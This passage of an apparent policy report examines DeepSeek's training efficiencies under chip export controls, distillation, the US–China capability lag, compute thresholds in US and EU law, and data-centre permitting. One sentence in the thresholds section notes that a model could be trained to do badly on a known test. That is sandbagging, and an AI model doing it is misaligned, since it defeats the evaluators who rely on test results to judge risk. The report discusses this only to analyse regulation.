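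6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A model that used all 671 billion parameters every time would have needed 18 times as much computation. Any laboratory would want this saving. DeepSeek was using an existing idea, which Google researchers had published for language models in 2017. The French company Mistral released an open model of this kind in 2023.

DeepSeek's V2 introduced multi-head latent attention, which compresses the memory used for attention. As a model writes, it looks back at every earlier token, and it stores a set of numbers for each token at each layer to avoid repeating work. DeepSeek's models store a much shorter list and reconstruct the full set from it. V3 stores 576 numbers per token per layer, while standard attention would store 32,768 in a model of its size. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites this method as an example of efficiency research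 in which China leads the world. But the method saves memory, and the H800 had as much memory as the H100. DeepSeek was cutting the cost of serving customers, which American companies also pay.

The memory needed grows with the length of the text. V4, released in April 2026, accepts up to a million tokens at once, according to Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026). V3 stores about 70 kilobytes per token, and at that rate a million tokens would fill about 70 of the 80 gigabytes on an H800. Developers anywhere who want to offer such long contexts cheaply have to compress this memory or avoid storing some of it.

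V3 also did most of its multiplications on 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which doubles the number of operations the chip can perform per second. Because 8-bit numbers cover a narrow range, DeepSeek gave each small block of numbers its own scale and kept the most sensitive calculations at higher precision. Owners of H100s could have done the same, but scarcity may have made DeepSeek more willing to take the risk. Epoch AI suggests that labs short of compute try risky methods that might save a lot of it, while a lab with a much larger training run loses more if an experiment fails.

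DeepSeek's clearest response to the controls was how it scheduled communication between chips. V3's experts sit on different chips, so tokens have to travel between them, and DeepSeek reported that this took about as long as the calculations. Waiting for each transfer to finish would have left the chips idle about half the time. DeepSeek therefore overlapped transfers with calculations, so that a chip works on one batch of data while another is in transit. It also set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage the traffic, and limited each token to at most four servers. And it avoided splitting single multiplications across several chips, a common technique that needs the fast connections Nvidia had removed from the H800. But any laboratory that trains a sparse model on thousands of chips has to deal with slow links between servers, so only part of this work was due to the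 export rule.

R1 added reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and learns from its successes. The usual method trains a second network, often as large as the model itself, to predict how well an answer will score. DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), instead samples several answers to the same question and compares each with their average score. If one answer in four is right, it receives a relative score of +1.73 and the three wrong ones receive −0.58 each, so the model learns most from answers that succeed where most attempts fail. Omitting the second network saves memory and computation on any chip.

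| Method | What it saves | Did it answer an export limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse expert layers | Calculation | No, and it increases traffic between chips |
| Compressed attention memory | Memory when serving users | No |
| 8-bit arithmetic | Calculation and memory | Only indirectly, by making risks more worthwhile |
| Communication scheduling | Time spent waiting for data | Yes, in part |
| GRPO | A second network in reinforcement learning | No |

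The $6 million covers only V3's final training run, not the earlier experiments, and assumes that chips rent for $2 an hour. R1 still took little compute for what it could do. Epoch AI estimates that it took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, against a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, the OpenAI model that introduced this kind of reasoning. But DeepSeek already knew from o1 that the approach worked, so the comparison overstates its efficiency.

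The effect of scarcity on DeepSeek is hard to isolate because the company was founded in 2023, after the first chip controls, so there is no earlier DeepSeek with unrestricted chips to compare it with. AI Under Heaven reports that, according to a person familiar with the company, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if not for ChatGPT. If so, an American product also influenced what DeepSeek chose to work on.

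### How much compute a discovery takes

If researchers need a lot of compute to find better algorithms, chip scarcity should slow them down, whatever it does to their motivation. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett 2025) was the first attempt to measure how much compute they need. (Peter Barnett works at MIRI and is not the Barnett who co-wrote the determinist essay.) He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their direct predecessors. For each one, he added up the operations in the experiments of the paper that introduced it and recorded the combined speed of the chips.

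Many of the discoveries took little computing power. The experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of V3's training run, on a single machine with eight chips. A quarter of the innovations took a negligible number of operations, because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently and can be checked without training a whole model. Some of these still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's memory across chips, used hardware with a combined speed of 50,000 trillion operations a second, equivalent to about 50 H100s.

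Barnett then asked how many of the 36 would have been possible under a limit on compute. Capping total operations at the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out about half, as would capping hardware at eight H100s. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states.

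The conclusion about export controls follows more easily than the one about caps. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, 256 times as many chips as the stricter hypothetical limit allows. But a cap that prevented half of all innovations would slow progress considerably. If all 36 innovations contributed equally to progress of 3× a year, half of them would give only √3, or about 1.7× a year. The compute needed for a given capability would then take more than twelve years to fall a thousandfold, instead of a little over six. Barnett points out that researchers under a cap would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones earlier, so the real loss would be smaller. He also thinks scarcity might lead them to innovations that take less compute to find and are more useful for small models, as Hicks's hypothesis predicts.

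He acknowledges that his method leaves out a lot of compute. Published papers describe experiments that worked but omit the failures that came before them, and often the later runs that showed an idea still worked in a much larger model. The sample also excludes everything OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep secret, and all the work on reasoning that produced R1.

The compute needed to develop new algorithms is also rising. Among innovations that used a significant number of operations, total operations grew 2.5× a year, while compute per dollar improved by only about 1.3×. If this continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take 1,000 H100s and about 10²⁴ FLOP, almost a third of what it took to train DeepSeek-V3. Export controls that barely affected algorithmic research in 2024 could therefore affect it much more by 2028.

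DeepSeek had developed five of the 17 innovations that Barnett catalogued for V3. That share is probably too high, since developers tend to cite their own work. Most of what made V3 efficient came from other laboratories, many of which had never faced export controls.

### Ideas that pay off at scale

An algorithm can take little compute to discover but a great deal of compute before it provides much benefit. In a 2025 study of the origins of algorithmic progress, Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the gains they could explain to the switch from older recurrent networks to the transformer. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run, which is why they found so little progress for very small models.

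A method that works better at larger scale can leave a laboratory with few chips further behind, even if that laboratory uses it too. Suppose, as an invented example, that a new method multiplies the value of each operation by (C/C₀)^0.2, where C is the compute in a training run and C₀ is the size at which the new method merely equals the old one. The multiplier is about 4 for a run a thousand times larger than C₀ and about 16 for a run a million times larger. Now suppose two laboratories both use the method in runs larger than C₀, and one has ten times the compute of the other. The larger one gets about 1.6 times as much from each operation as the smaller one does, so publishing the method helps both but widens the gap between them from 10-fold to about 16-fold.

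Gundlach's and Barnett's results are compatible because Barnett measured how much compute the first experiments used, while Gundlach measured how much the methods helped in use. Eight chips were enough to invent the transformer, but experiments on eight chips could not have shown how well it would work in a model the size of GPT-4.

Epoch AI argues that laboratories with plenty of compute should innovate faster. The experiments that take up most of a laboratory's compute often test whether a method still works at larger scale. Richer laboratories can also hire the researchers they want. OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living. OpenAI and Google developed modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. This is limited evidence that compute speeds up innovation, because these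 companies also had the talent and an early start, and Epoch AI concedes that the discoveries may not have needed much compute.

Methods that save compute spread beyond the laboratory that found them. DeepSeek publishes its methods, so American companies can use them on far more chips. Poorer laboratories also copy richer ones, but copying takes time. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months, with about half the compute, but its model scored 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for the original. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that they can't learn what works just by reading other laboratories' research.

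### Copying a model instead of improving the method

Scarcity can also lead a laboratory to copy another's work through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another model. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, lists distillation among China's responses to its shortage of compute, alongside industrial espionage and efforts to obtain more chips. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that some laboratories, short of chips and good data, trained on outputs from Anthropic's Claude because it was faster than building their own infrastructure. Hicks's hypothesis predicts that people will economise on a scarce input, but not that they will invent new methods to do it.

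Distillation reduces the need for the kind of training that now uses the most compute. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American companies use over half their compute on techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A model learning by trial and error may need many attempts to find a good solution, whereas distillation trains it directly on a solution from another model. One small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples that a larger DeepSeek model had written.

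Anthropic has published most of the evidence that Chinese companies distil at scale. Helen Toner, the head of CSET, told a Senate committee that Anthropic's first accusations involved 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges with Claude (Toner, 2026). By September 2026, Anthropic's reported total had passed 180 million exchanges in five months, 151 million of which it attributed to Alibaba. These figures come from a company that wants Congress to outlaw the practice, but they are technically plausible. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 took about 4 billion tokens, and that MiniMax alone could have collected 100 billion from Claude.

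It is uncertain how much distillation helped. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* examined what Anthropic accused the first three companies of using Claude for and judged the impact "very mixed". Interconnected, a different newsletter, argued that independent laboratories distil because they lack their own data, and that large technology companies depend on it much less. It noted that Anthropic had not caught any of the large companies, but this was before the accusation against Alibaba. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of skills, and by far more on a narrow test. Distillation works less well for smaller models. On a hard mathematics competition, R1 scored 80% and a 32-billion-parameter distilled version scored 73%, but a 1.5-billion-parameter version scored only 29%.

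ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven reports two explanations, fear of the White House and a strategic judgement that distillation can at best keep narrowing the gap with competitors and will hardly ever let ByteDance overtake them. If that judgement is right, a chip shortage that encourages distillation may lead Chinese laboratories to do less original research than they otherwise would.

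### Sixteen times the compute and thirteen months

The Institute for Progress has tried to measure the effects of both compute and distillation in months of American lead. By ChinaTalk's account, the calculation starts from the 16-fold American advantage in compute, which already allows for the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The institute infers from how capabilities have grown with compute in the past that this advantage should produce a lead of 13 months. It then estimates, from evidence such as the R1 experiments, that distillation cuts the lead by 6.5 months, to about 6.5.

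The conversion from chips to months depends on how fast the leader's effective compute grows. If it grows by a factor g each year, a laboratory with R times less compute is behind by

12 × ln R / ln g months.

With R = 16, a lead of 13 months implies that g is about 13, close to the 15× a year that results from fivefold growth in physical compute and 3× algorithmic progress. On the same scale, 6.5 months corresponds to a factor of √16, or 4, which is why 80,000 Hours compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. This also fits Epoch AI's "several-fold", although both estimates rely partly on the same R1 experiments.

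The result changes a lot with other published inputs. The AI Futures Project puts the American advantage in compute at only five to one. Just Security, an online law and security journal, cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that gives the United States 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14%, which is also about five to one. Anson Ho's best guess is that algorithms improve by 10× a year, rather than 3×.

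| American advantage in compute | Lead if algorithms improve 3× a year | Lead if they improve 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 | 7 months | 5 months |
| 16 to 1 | 12 months | 8.5 months |

(Physical compute grows fivefold a year in all four cases.)

If the American advantage in compute is five to one, compute alone explains a lead of seven months or less, so distillation isn't needed to explain why the lead is no larger. The 16-fold figure compares leading laboratories, which is probably more relevant to who builds the best model than the Federal Reserve's comparison of countries. But American laboratories also use much of their compute to serve customers, so neither ratio measures how much compute each side uses for research and training.

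The calculation also assumes that both sides would be equally efficient if nobody copied, so it can't be used to judge whether Chinese algorithms are better or worse. If scarcity had made Chinese researchers twice as efficient, that would account for about 3 of the 13 months, and distillation would account for correspondingly less of the recovery. The only direct evidence for the size of distillation's effect comes from a few experiments, in which the gain ranged from several-fold to several hundredfold or more, depending on the test.

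### The measured gap

The estimated remainder of 6.5 months is close to other measurements. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind and thought the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that the agency probably has a political agenda and that an independent index showed a steady gap. According to NDTV, the UK's AI Security Institute found that the gap was narrowing, with leading Chinese open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.

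Some of this disagreement is noise. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that companies release models only every few weeks or months, so the measured gap jumps with each release even if the underlying progress is smooth. Dating models by their public release also understates the American lead, because American companies often use their best models internally for months first. ChinaTalk therefore adds two months to the lead. This makes the Institute for Progress's figures harder to reconcile. If compute alone gives a lead of 13 months and the true lead is nine, then distillation, efficiency and copied ideas together gain China only four months.

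Comparing test scores instead of dates can make one side appear to be catching up. Abiri argues that American advantages disappear quickly, because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in 13 months. But *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that two sides' scores on any test with a maximum will eventually converge, even if one side's compute grows exponentially faster, because both approach 100%. On a scale without a maximum, such as the length of task a model can complete, the same two models may keep diverging. A narrowing gap in scores is therefore poor evidence that Chinese algorithms are improving faster.

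Recent events may provide a better test. In late 2026 Anthropic said that new defences had cut distillers' data collection by 90–99%, though it does not expect the effect to last. If distillation was worth half the lead, the lead should now grow. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, in Tom's Hardware, reported in November that it might reach nine months. But the rule on remote access to chips arrived at almost the same time, so it will be hard to tell which caused any slowdown.

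### Direction more than pace

Export controls led DeepSeek's engineers to design their training around the H800's slower links. With unrestricted H100s, they would probably have scheduled communication more simply and split calculations across chips in the usual way. But they would almost certainly still have used sparse experts, compressed attention memory and GRPO, all of which save money on any chip. Most of these techniques built on ideas from laboratories that faced no legal limits on the chips they could buy.

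Little evidence suggests that the controls changed the overall pace of algorithmic progress. A large and lasting acceleration in China should have shortened the lag, and a large slowdown should have lengthened it, but it has stayed around seven months, partly because of distillation. Small effects in either direction could easily be hidden in such noisy data. They could also cancel out, for example if a shortage makes researchers more careful with experiments but lets them run fewer.

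The export controls did affect which problems Chinese engineers worked on, and they made copying American models more attractive. DeepSeek then published its methods for using less compute, so anyone could use them, including the laboratories with the most chips.

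## Compute thresholds in American and European law

DeepSeek's cheaper training methods create a problem for any law that uses training compute to decide which models deserve scrutiny. Such a law sets a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties or prohibitions apply. President Biden introduced the first such threshold in an executive order in October 2023. The European Union adopted its own in 2024, and California and New York have since done the same. Each threshold was close to the amount of compute used to train the largest models of 2023, so the rules reflect the state of the technology at that time.

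### Why lawmakers chose compute

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains why it is difficult for lawmakers to regulate dangerous capabilities directly, though that would be ideal. A developer can test a model's capabilities only after paying to train it. Evaluators have no standard tests, and two competent teams may reach different conclusions. A developer could also train a model to do badly on a known test. Testing can show that a model has a capability, but it can rarely show that a model lacks one.

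Training compute avoids most of these problems. Developers book chips long before a training run and know roughly how many operations it will take. Suppose a company has 10,000 A100 chips, each capable of 312 trillion operations a second, and runs them at 40% of their maximum speed. It will reach 10²⁵ operations after about three months and 10²⁶ after two and a half years. Cloud providers bill by the chip-hour, so an inspector could check the company's figure against its invoices. Large training runs are also expensive, which keeps universities and small companies out of the law's reach.

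Compute is a less reliable guide to risk than to overall performance. More compute predictably lowers a model's loss, but particular abilities can appear abruptly. Versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could do almost no arithmetic when trained with less than about 2 × 10²² operations, but scores rose sharply above that level. Some researchers think such jumps come from tests that give no credit for nearly correct answers. Either way, regulators cannot tell from the compute figure what a model will be able to do. This uncertainty is a reason to examine the largest models closely and to doubt any particular threshold.

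### The laws and their status

Biden's order required companies to tell the government about plans to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They also had to report how they protected its weights and what they found when they tried to make it misbehave. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³. No known model had reached 10²⁶, which was about five times the training compute of GPT-4. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

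The original draft of the European Union's AI Act regulated AI systems by how people used them, whatever the technology. ChatGPT appeared while lawmakers were still negotiating, and they responded by adding separate rules for general-purpose models, according to CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". Its developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the developer has two weeks to notify the EU's AI Office and may argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it is as capable as those above it.

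These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now inspect models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A package of amendments had just postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses, but the power to fine model developers took effect on schedule (The Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (Mondaq, *AI Act Implementation*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. Some asked about safety and security, while others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act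 Investigatory Powers*.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10²⁶ threshold but imposes lighter duties. New York's RAISE Act largely follows SB 53.

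| Measure | Threshold (operations) | Main duties | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biological models | Report training plans, security and test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ | Notify, evaluate, reduce risks, report incidents | In force, with fines since August 2026 |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | 10²⁶ and over $100 million | Write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down | Vetoed |
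| California SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | 10²⁶, with a similar revenue test | Similar to SB 53 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

### Compute that the thresholds miss

When negotiators drafted the AI Act, pre-training used 90–99% of a model's training compute, according to an article that Epoch AI wrote with policy staff at Google DeepMind. Total training compute was then a fair guide to what a model could do. Developers have since improved models in several ways that this total reflects poorly or not at all.

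The biggest change is reasoning training, the reinforcement learning after pre-training that produced R1. OpenAI's o1 probably used less than 10% more training compute than GPT-4o, probably its base model. Yet o1 scored 77% on a test of difficult science questions, up from GPT-4o's 48%, and 95% on hard mathematics problems, up from 50%. Part of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer before it answered. Spending the same compute on more pre-training would have made almost no difference. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an experimental precursor to R1, improved from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition after reinforcement learning that took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. A law that adds up operations gives those used in reasoning training the same weight as those used in pre-training.

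R1 used an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half the European threshold. The Commission could designate such a model individually, but only after someone had noticed what the model could do.

Distillation causes a different accounting problem. Meta trained its smaller Llama 4 models partly on the outputs of a much larger one, Behemoth. Regulators usually count the compute used to train the smaller model but not the larger one, although the larger model largely determines what the smaller one can learn. Developers also use AI models to write training data. Generating this data for Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training. The AI Act counts compute used to generate such data, but Biden's order did not. Neither clearly covered reward models, the separate networks that score answers during reinforcement learning.

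Developers and users can also improve a finished model by giving it more compute at run time. They can let it reason for longer, ask it the same question many times and keep the best answer, or connect it to a web browser and programming tools. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing threshold law imposes duties based on run-time compute. Some post-training and run-time techniques improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. A regulator could allow for these gains by lowering the threshold in advance, but that could bring many more models under the law. Dividing the European threshold by 20, for example, would give 5 × 10²³, and more than 200 models had already passed 10²³ by early 2025.

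A leading laboratory's newest model may not be its largest. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. GPT-5 was the more capable model, probably because OpenAI had put more effort into post-training a smaller model.

### How fast a fixed threshold erodes

Algorithmic progress would weaken a threshold even if developers never changed how they divided up their compute. Suppose a capability takes C operations to train today and algorithms improve by a factor a each year. After t years, the same capability takes C/aᵗ operations. It is therefore k times cheaper in compute once aᵗ = k, which happens after

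t = ln k / ln a years.

The cost of training a model to a given capability falls faster than the number of operations required, because chips also get cheaper. If performance per dollar grows 1.49× a year, as Epoch AI has measured, the denominator for cost becomes ln a + ln 1.49.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Years to 10 times less compute | Years to 100 times less compute | Years to 100 times less money |
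|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.1 | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| 6× | 1.3 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 60× | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

The American threshold is ten times the European one. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a capability that first appears in a model trained with 10²⁶ operations would need only 10²⁵ after about two years. A model trained with only that much compute would then fall outside the European presumption too. The 60× row uses Scher's high estimate of catch-up progress, which is too uncertain to support a three-year forecast.

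The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took roughly 50 times the European threshold. A threshold meant to cover only the leading models would have to rise fivefold a year too, making it 125 times higher after three years. If the aim were instead to keep covering models with a particular capability, the threshold would have to fall. At threefold a year, it would be 27 times lower after three years, and more than 3,000 times below the other threshold. A single threshold can't serve both purposes for long, so a legislature has to choose one before it can judge whether its threshold is out of date.

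### Followers and leaders

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more people can reach a given capability. Training a network to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The performance effect is that anyone can train a better model on the same budget, including the leading developers, who can move on to new capabilities while others reproduce their old ones.

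Suppose a laboratory has enough compute for 10²⁶ operations and has just trained a model with a dangerous new skill. If algorithms improve 3× a year and nobody's compute changes, the erosion formula implies that a company with a hundredth of the laboratory's compute can reproduce the skill in 4.2 years, and a group with a ten-thousandth in 8.4 years. By the time the company succeeds, the laboratory can train a model that would originally have needed 10²⁸ operations. In practice, leading laboratories have increased their spending much faster than others, so their lead may grow.

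Pilz and colleagues conclude that the largest spenders will usually be the first to discover a dangerous capability. This makes a fairly strong case for using thresholds as an early warning system. A regulator who watches a handful of very large training runs will probably see most new dangers when they first appear, and will have years to prepare before other developers catch up. If a model turns out to be good at designing pathogens, for example, the government could require companies that make DNA to screen their orders. A threshold will not stop other developers from reaching the same capability later, because the compute they need falls every year.

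The early warning is also incomplete. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ operations to train, a hundred-thousandth of the European threshold. Pilz and colleagues add that leaders lose their advantage where extra performance stops being useful. Computers could recognise handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, and more investment in the problem after that achieved little.

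Fogelson and colleagues prove that developers' scores converge on any test with a maximum, even if some developers have small, fixed budgets while leaders' spending grows exponentially. On a measure without a maximum, the gap closes only if performance grows extremely slowly with effective compute C, more slowly than log(log C). The length of task a model can complete appears to grow much faster, as a power of compute, so leaders would keep pulling ahead on that measure.

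The choice of measure can change the result even for the same two models. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times the compute under one widely used scaling law. Suppose that algorithms improve 3× a year, chips 1.49× per dollar and the leader's physical compute 5×. The fixed-budget developer then halves its error rate every three years, and the leader every 1.7 years. If both begin with 20% errors:

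| After | Fixed-budget developer | Leader | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 10% | 5.7% | 4.3 points | 1.7 |
| 6 years | 5% | 1.6% | 3.4 points | 3 |
| 12 years | 1.3% | 0.13% | 1.1 points | 9 |

People who need a tool that works most of the time will soon stop noticing the difference, but it will matter more every year to those who need a long chain of steps done without a mistake.

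Many dangerous capabilities probably resemble the first case. If a model can reliably guide a novice through a difficult step in making a weapon, it matters little that another model does it slightly better. Fogelson and colleagues think that low-budget developers will eventually reach such capabilities, so restricting compute would only delay them. They assume that everyone gains access to better algorithms. If leading laboratories kept their methods secret, other developers would catch up more slowly, but they would still catch up unless shared progress stopped altogether. Other dangers depend on having the better model, as when an attacker's model competes with a defender's.

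### Hooker's criticism and the defenders' reply

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that thresholds are likely to fail. She points out that none of the laws includes a justification for setting its threshold at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. Nobody has shown that a new kind of risk begins at those levels, and known harms such as toxic output and leaks of private data occur in much smaller models.

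Hooker also thinks the link between size and performance is weakening. On a public leaderboard, the best average score among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Llama-3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which had over 20 times as many parameters. This evidence is weaker than it looks because parameter count is a poor measure of training compute, since a small model can train on much more data. It does show that a newer small model can be more capable than an older large one, as the erosion formula predicts.

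Her criticism of how the laws count operations is more persuasive. The laws do not make clear whether to count all the experts in a model with sparse expert layers, or how to treat a product that combines several models. Biden's order applied its lower threshold to models trained "primarily" on biological data, so a developer could avoid it by keeping such data below half the total. At least one model exceeded that threshold sixfold without appearing more dangerous than its predecessors. Two models can also take the same number of operations even if only one has had safety training.

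Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk but reply that Hooker misunderstands the purpose of thresholds. They think a threshold should be a first filter that identifies models for regulators to examine and makes developers spend money on studying the risks. Tests of a model's capabilities should then determine which safeguards it needs. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, its developer has to write some reports and run some evaluations, which they consider a tolerable cost for a company that can afford such a model. They add that the American order and the AI Act mostly worked this way.

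Treating the threshold as a filter answers the complaint that compute does not measure risk, since a filter can be useful without being exact. It does not help with dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody has to test them. Heim and Koessler also recommended counting only pre-training compute, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total. That was reasonable in 2024, but today it would leave out much of what makes the best models capable. The filter argument also fails if crossing the threshold makes training illegal, as it would under a proposed treaty to halt AI development.

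### Updating the threshold

Heim and Koessler want regulators to update thresholds but recognise that it isn't obvious which way to move them. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold, and evidence that models of a certain size are harmless is a reason to raise it. Cheaper compute is another reason to raise it, because otherwise the law gradually covers companies that cannot easily afford to comply.

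Europe's experience suggests that politics will influence the choice of threshold. The AI Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when technology changes. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher one to reduce the burden on their own companies. Some experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also supported a revision. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review among the Commission's priorities for that year. In April, the Commission had still not committed to a change, although Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). The threshold was still 10²⁵ in September.

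A law could instead adjust its threshold automatically. One proposal is to state the threshold in effective compute, for example as 10²⁵ operations at the efficiency of 2023, much as governments adjust pensions for inflation. After three years the threshold would fall to 3.7 × 10²³ operations if algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, or to 4.6 × 10²² if it improves 6×. Unlike with inflation, there is no agreed measure of this improvement, so a company could challenge almost any figure in court.

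Hooker proposes a relative threshold, such as the top 5–10% of each year's models on an index that combines compute with tests of particular risks. Such a threshold would never become irrelevant, and inspectors would have a predictable amount of work. But it would always select the same share of models, even if all of them were harmless or all were dangerous. Developers would also lose the main advantage of a fixed number, which is knowing before training whether the law will apply to them.

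Epoch AI's more basic objection to updating compute thresholds is that regulators now have to compare several kinds of compute with very different effects, and nobody knows how these combine. Occasional updates would work if pre-training were simply becoming more efficient. Epoch AI suggests regulating whole companies or particular uses of AI as well. SB 53 already does this in part by applying its main duties to companies with over $500 million in revenue, whichever technique improved their models.

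### Would developers train to stay below a threshold?

Nvidia designed the A800 to fit under an export limit, and a developer could in principle design a model to stay under a compute threshold. *Beyond Training* lists four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, enlarging a model that someone has already trained, and using unusually large amounts of compute at run time. All four also save money, which makes motives hard to judge. If a developer shifts from pre-training to reasoning, outsiders can't tell whether it wants to avoid a law or get more from its chips.

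GPT-5 is a useful test of whether thresholds lead developers to limit training compute, because it used less than its predecessor. When OpenAI released it in August 2025, Trump had already revoked the federal order and SB 53 was not yet law, so no American threshold was in force. GPT-5 was probably well above the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations, since GPT-4 was. OpenAI therefore had a good commercial reason to use less compute but little legal reason. DeepSeek's R1 did stay below the European threshold, but a shortage of chips may explain that.

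The incentives to avoid these laws are also weak. Nvidia would have lost its Chinese sales of a chip that exceeded the export limits, whereas a laboratory that crosses a compute threshold can still sell its model. Notifying, testing and reporting cost little compared with a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and deliberately training a weaker model would usually cost the laboratory more. Avoidance is more likely among medium-sized companies just below a threshold, and a cluster of models slightly under 10²⁵ operations would be a sign of it. Companies of any size would be more likely to avoid the thresholds if the duties became much heavier.

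### Rules that followed the models

The technology clearly came first. European lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models because of ChatGPT, and both they and Biden's officials used GPT-4's size as a reference point. Developers then changed their methods for technical and commercial reasons, and lawmakers have begun to respond. SB 53, for instance, counts compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Without compute thresholds, lawmakers would probably have decided which companies to cover by revenue, number of users or lists of capabilities, and the leading laboratories would probably have trained much the same models.

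The thresholds have probably had almost no effect on the level or pace of progress, since none adopted so far limits how much compute a developer may use. They may slightly influence its direction by making laboratories spend more on testing and security. They mainly affect who has information and who bears legal duties. Officials can learn about the largest models from their developers, and smaller developers are exempt from the extra duties until their training runs cross a threshold.

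## Electricity, permits and the building of data centres

Even without a legal limit on compute, a developer can use only the chips it can power, and that depends on county boards, air-quality regulators and grid operators. These bodies exist to protect neighbours, keep the air clean and prevent blackouts. In 2026 some of them temporarily stopped approving data centres, and these pauses are a good test of whether institutions can slow AI without trying to govern it.

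### From an empty site to a running cluster

A developer needs land, permission to build on it and a study of whether the grid can carry the extra load. It also needs a substation with large transformers, a source of electricity, a building and the chips. Much of this work can go on at the same time, so the slowest step matters more than the sum. Epoch AI has estimated several of the durations. Others come from a presentation that ERCOT (2026) gave to the Texas utility commission. (ERCOT, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas, runs most of the state's grid.)

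| Step | Typical time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Land and local permits | No standard figure | none |
| Grid connection study | 8 to 9 months, as Texas planned it in 2026 | ERCOT |
| Last stability check before switching on | 5 to 8 months | ERCOT |
| Slowest electrical equipment | 18 months or more | ERCOT |
| Large power plant | 2 to 3 years | Epoch AI |
| Data centre building | 1 to 2 years, or up to 3 for the largest | Epoch AI |
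| Tens of thousands of chips | About 6 months | Epoch AI |

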